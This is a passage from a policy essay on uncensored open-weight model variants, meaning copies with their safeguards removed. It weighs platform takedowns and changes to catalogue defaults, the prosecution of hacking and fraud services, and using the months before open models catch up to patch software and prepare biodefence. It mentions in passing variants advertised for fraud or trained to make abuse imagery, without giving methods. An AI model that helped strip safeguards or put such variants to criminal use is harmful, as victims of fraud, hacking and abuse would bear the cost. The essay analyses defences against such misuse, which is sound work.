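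The company suggests that acting against the few large redistributors would affect more of the supply than acting against the thousand or so producers. This is plausible in the short run because three accounts made about half of the copies. But compressing a model is easy with free tools, and someone else could still convert the originals. Several accounts may also have copied the same variant, in which case removing half of the copies would remove far fewer than half of the distinct variants.

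Publishers could also move to other platforms, which already carry many of the same variants. Or they could stay and give their models innocuous names, which would make the variants harder to count and study.

Removing whole accounts would also hurt people who have done nothing wrong. The third-largest publisher of uncensored copies has published about 70 other models for each one. One community of about 4,000 people converts models for Apple computers, and its 218 uncensored copies make up less than half its output. Removing individual repositories would avoid most of this damage, but novelists and security teams would still lose variants they use lawfully.

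A platform could reasonably start with the clearest cases, such as models whose makers advertise them for fraud or have trained them to produce images of child abuse. The 178 malicious datasets in the census are another good target because they are few, probably have fewer innocent uses than a general-purpose uncensored variant, and can be used to train new variants.

Changing which models a catalogue offers by default could achieve more than thousands of individual removals. If Ollama stopped listing the family of uncensored variants that many applications use, many casual users and developers would probably take whatever replaced it, though a determined criminal would find it elsewhere in minutes. This would lower the formula's term for the share of actors who try. It would mostly reduce harms that many people commit on impulse, and would do very little to prevent a planned attack.

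### Prosecuting misuse

Laws against hacking, fraud and child abuse apply whichever model an offender used, so the spread of uncensored variants does not weaken them. Some newer laws, such as the US Take It Down Act of 2025, take the same approach. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of real people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Prosecutors don't have to prove which model produced an image or who removed the model's safeguards.

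Governments can prosecute hackers under ordinary criminal law, but recent cases show that this can be slow. In July 2026 a British court sentenced two leading members of the group Scattered Spider, aged 20 and 18, to five and a half years each for breaking into Transport for London's network in 2024. American prosecutors link the group to more than 100 intrusions and over $100 million in ransom payments. Uren reports that the FBI does not arrest juveniles, because there is no federal juvenile system, and that the threat of prison hardly deters teenagers. If AI agents enable beginners to carry out serious hacks, more attackers may be teenagers.

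Police may achieve more by prosecuting people who sell criminal services. In the same month, German and American authorities shut down Kratos, a service that rented out tools for phishing (tricking people into giving up their passwords), and disrupted 200 servers. Indonesian police arrested the service's developer. A website that sells hacking help from an uncensored variant has similar weak points because it needs customers, payments and servers, and closing it cuts off customers who can't run a model themselves. Police have no such leads on someone who runs a variant privately until that person commits a crime. Prosecution also comes too late for the worst attacks and does little about offenders whose own governments protect them.

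### Using the months before open models catch up

Stronger defences work whether an attacker uses a closed, open or uncensored model, which makes them the most dependable measure once uncensored variants circulate. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel also argue in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that technical safeguards need support from society's preparedness. Open models match the hacking ability of closed ones after about four to seven months, which gives defenders a predictable period in which to act. A government that sees a closed model pass a dangerous threshold can therefore expect open models to follow, and set a deadline for being ready.

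Defenders should get access to the new closed model as early as possible. The White House framework gives unnamed "trusted partners" access before release, and Axios reports that it was unclear whether foreign governments would qualify. If defenders could use a model throughout the 30-day review, their head start would grow by a month. The June order on Anthropic's models shortened defenders' head start, because every user lost nearly three weeks of access, between a tenth and a sixth of the time before an equally capable open model could be expected.

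Repairs then have to keep pace with discoveries. In July the maintainers of the Linux kernel disclosed 442 vulnerabilities in three days, and AI tools probably found them, according to Uren's newsletter. Many important open-source projects depend on small teams, some of them volunteers, so governments could get more from the head start by paying people to write and check repairs than by funding more searches.

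The last step is to get the repairs installed, and months may not be enough time for that. A public body should start with systems that are exposed to the internet and easy to update. Hospitals and utilities that cannot update old equipment in time can disconnect it from other networks, or at least practise working without it.

Governments need more time to prepare for biological threats. If defence against an engineered virus takes years, as Amodei argues, four to seven months of warning is not enough. Governments would have to build up vaccine production, surveillance for new outbreaks and screening of orders for genetic material before any model, open or closed, reaches the level of capability they fear.
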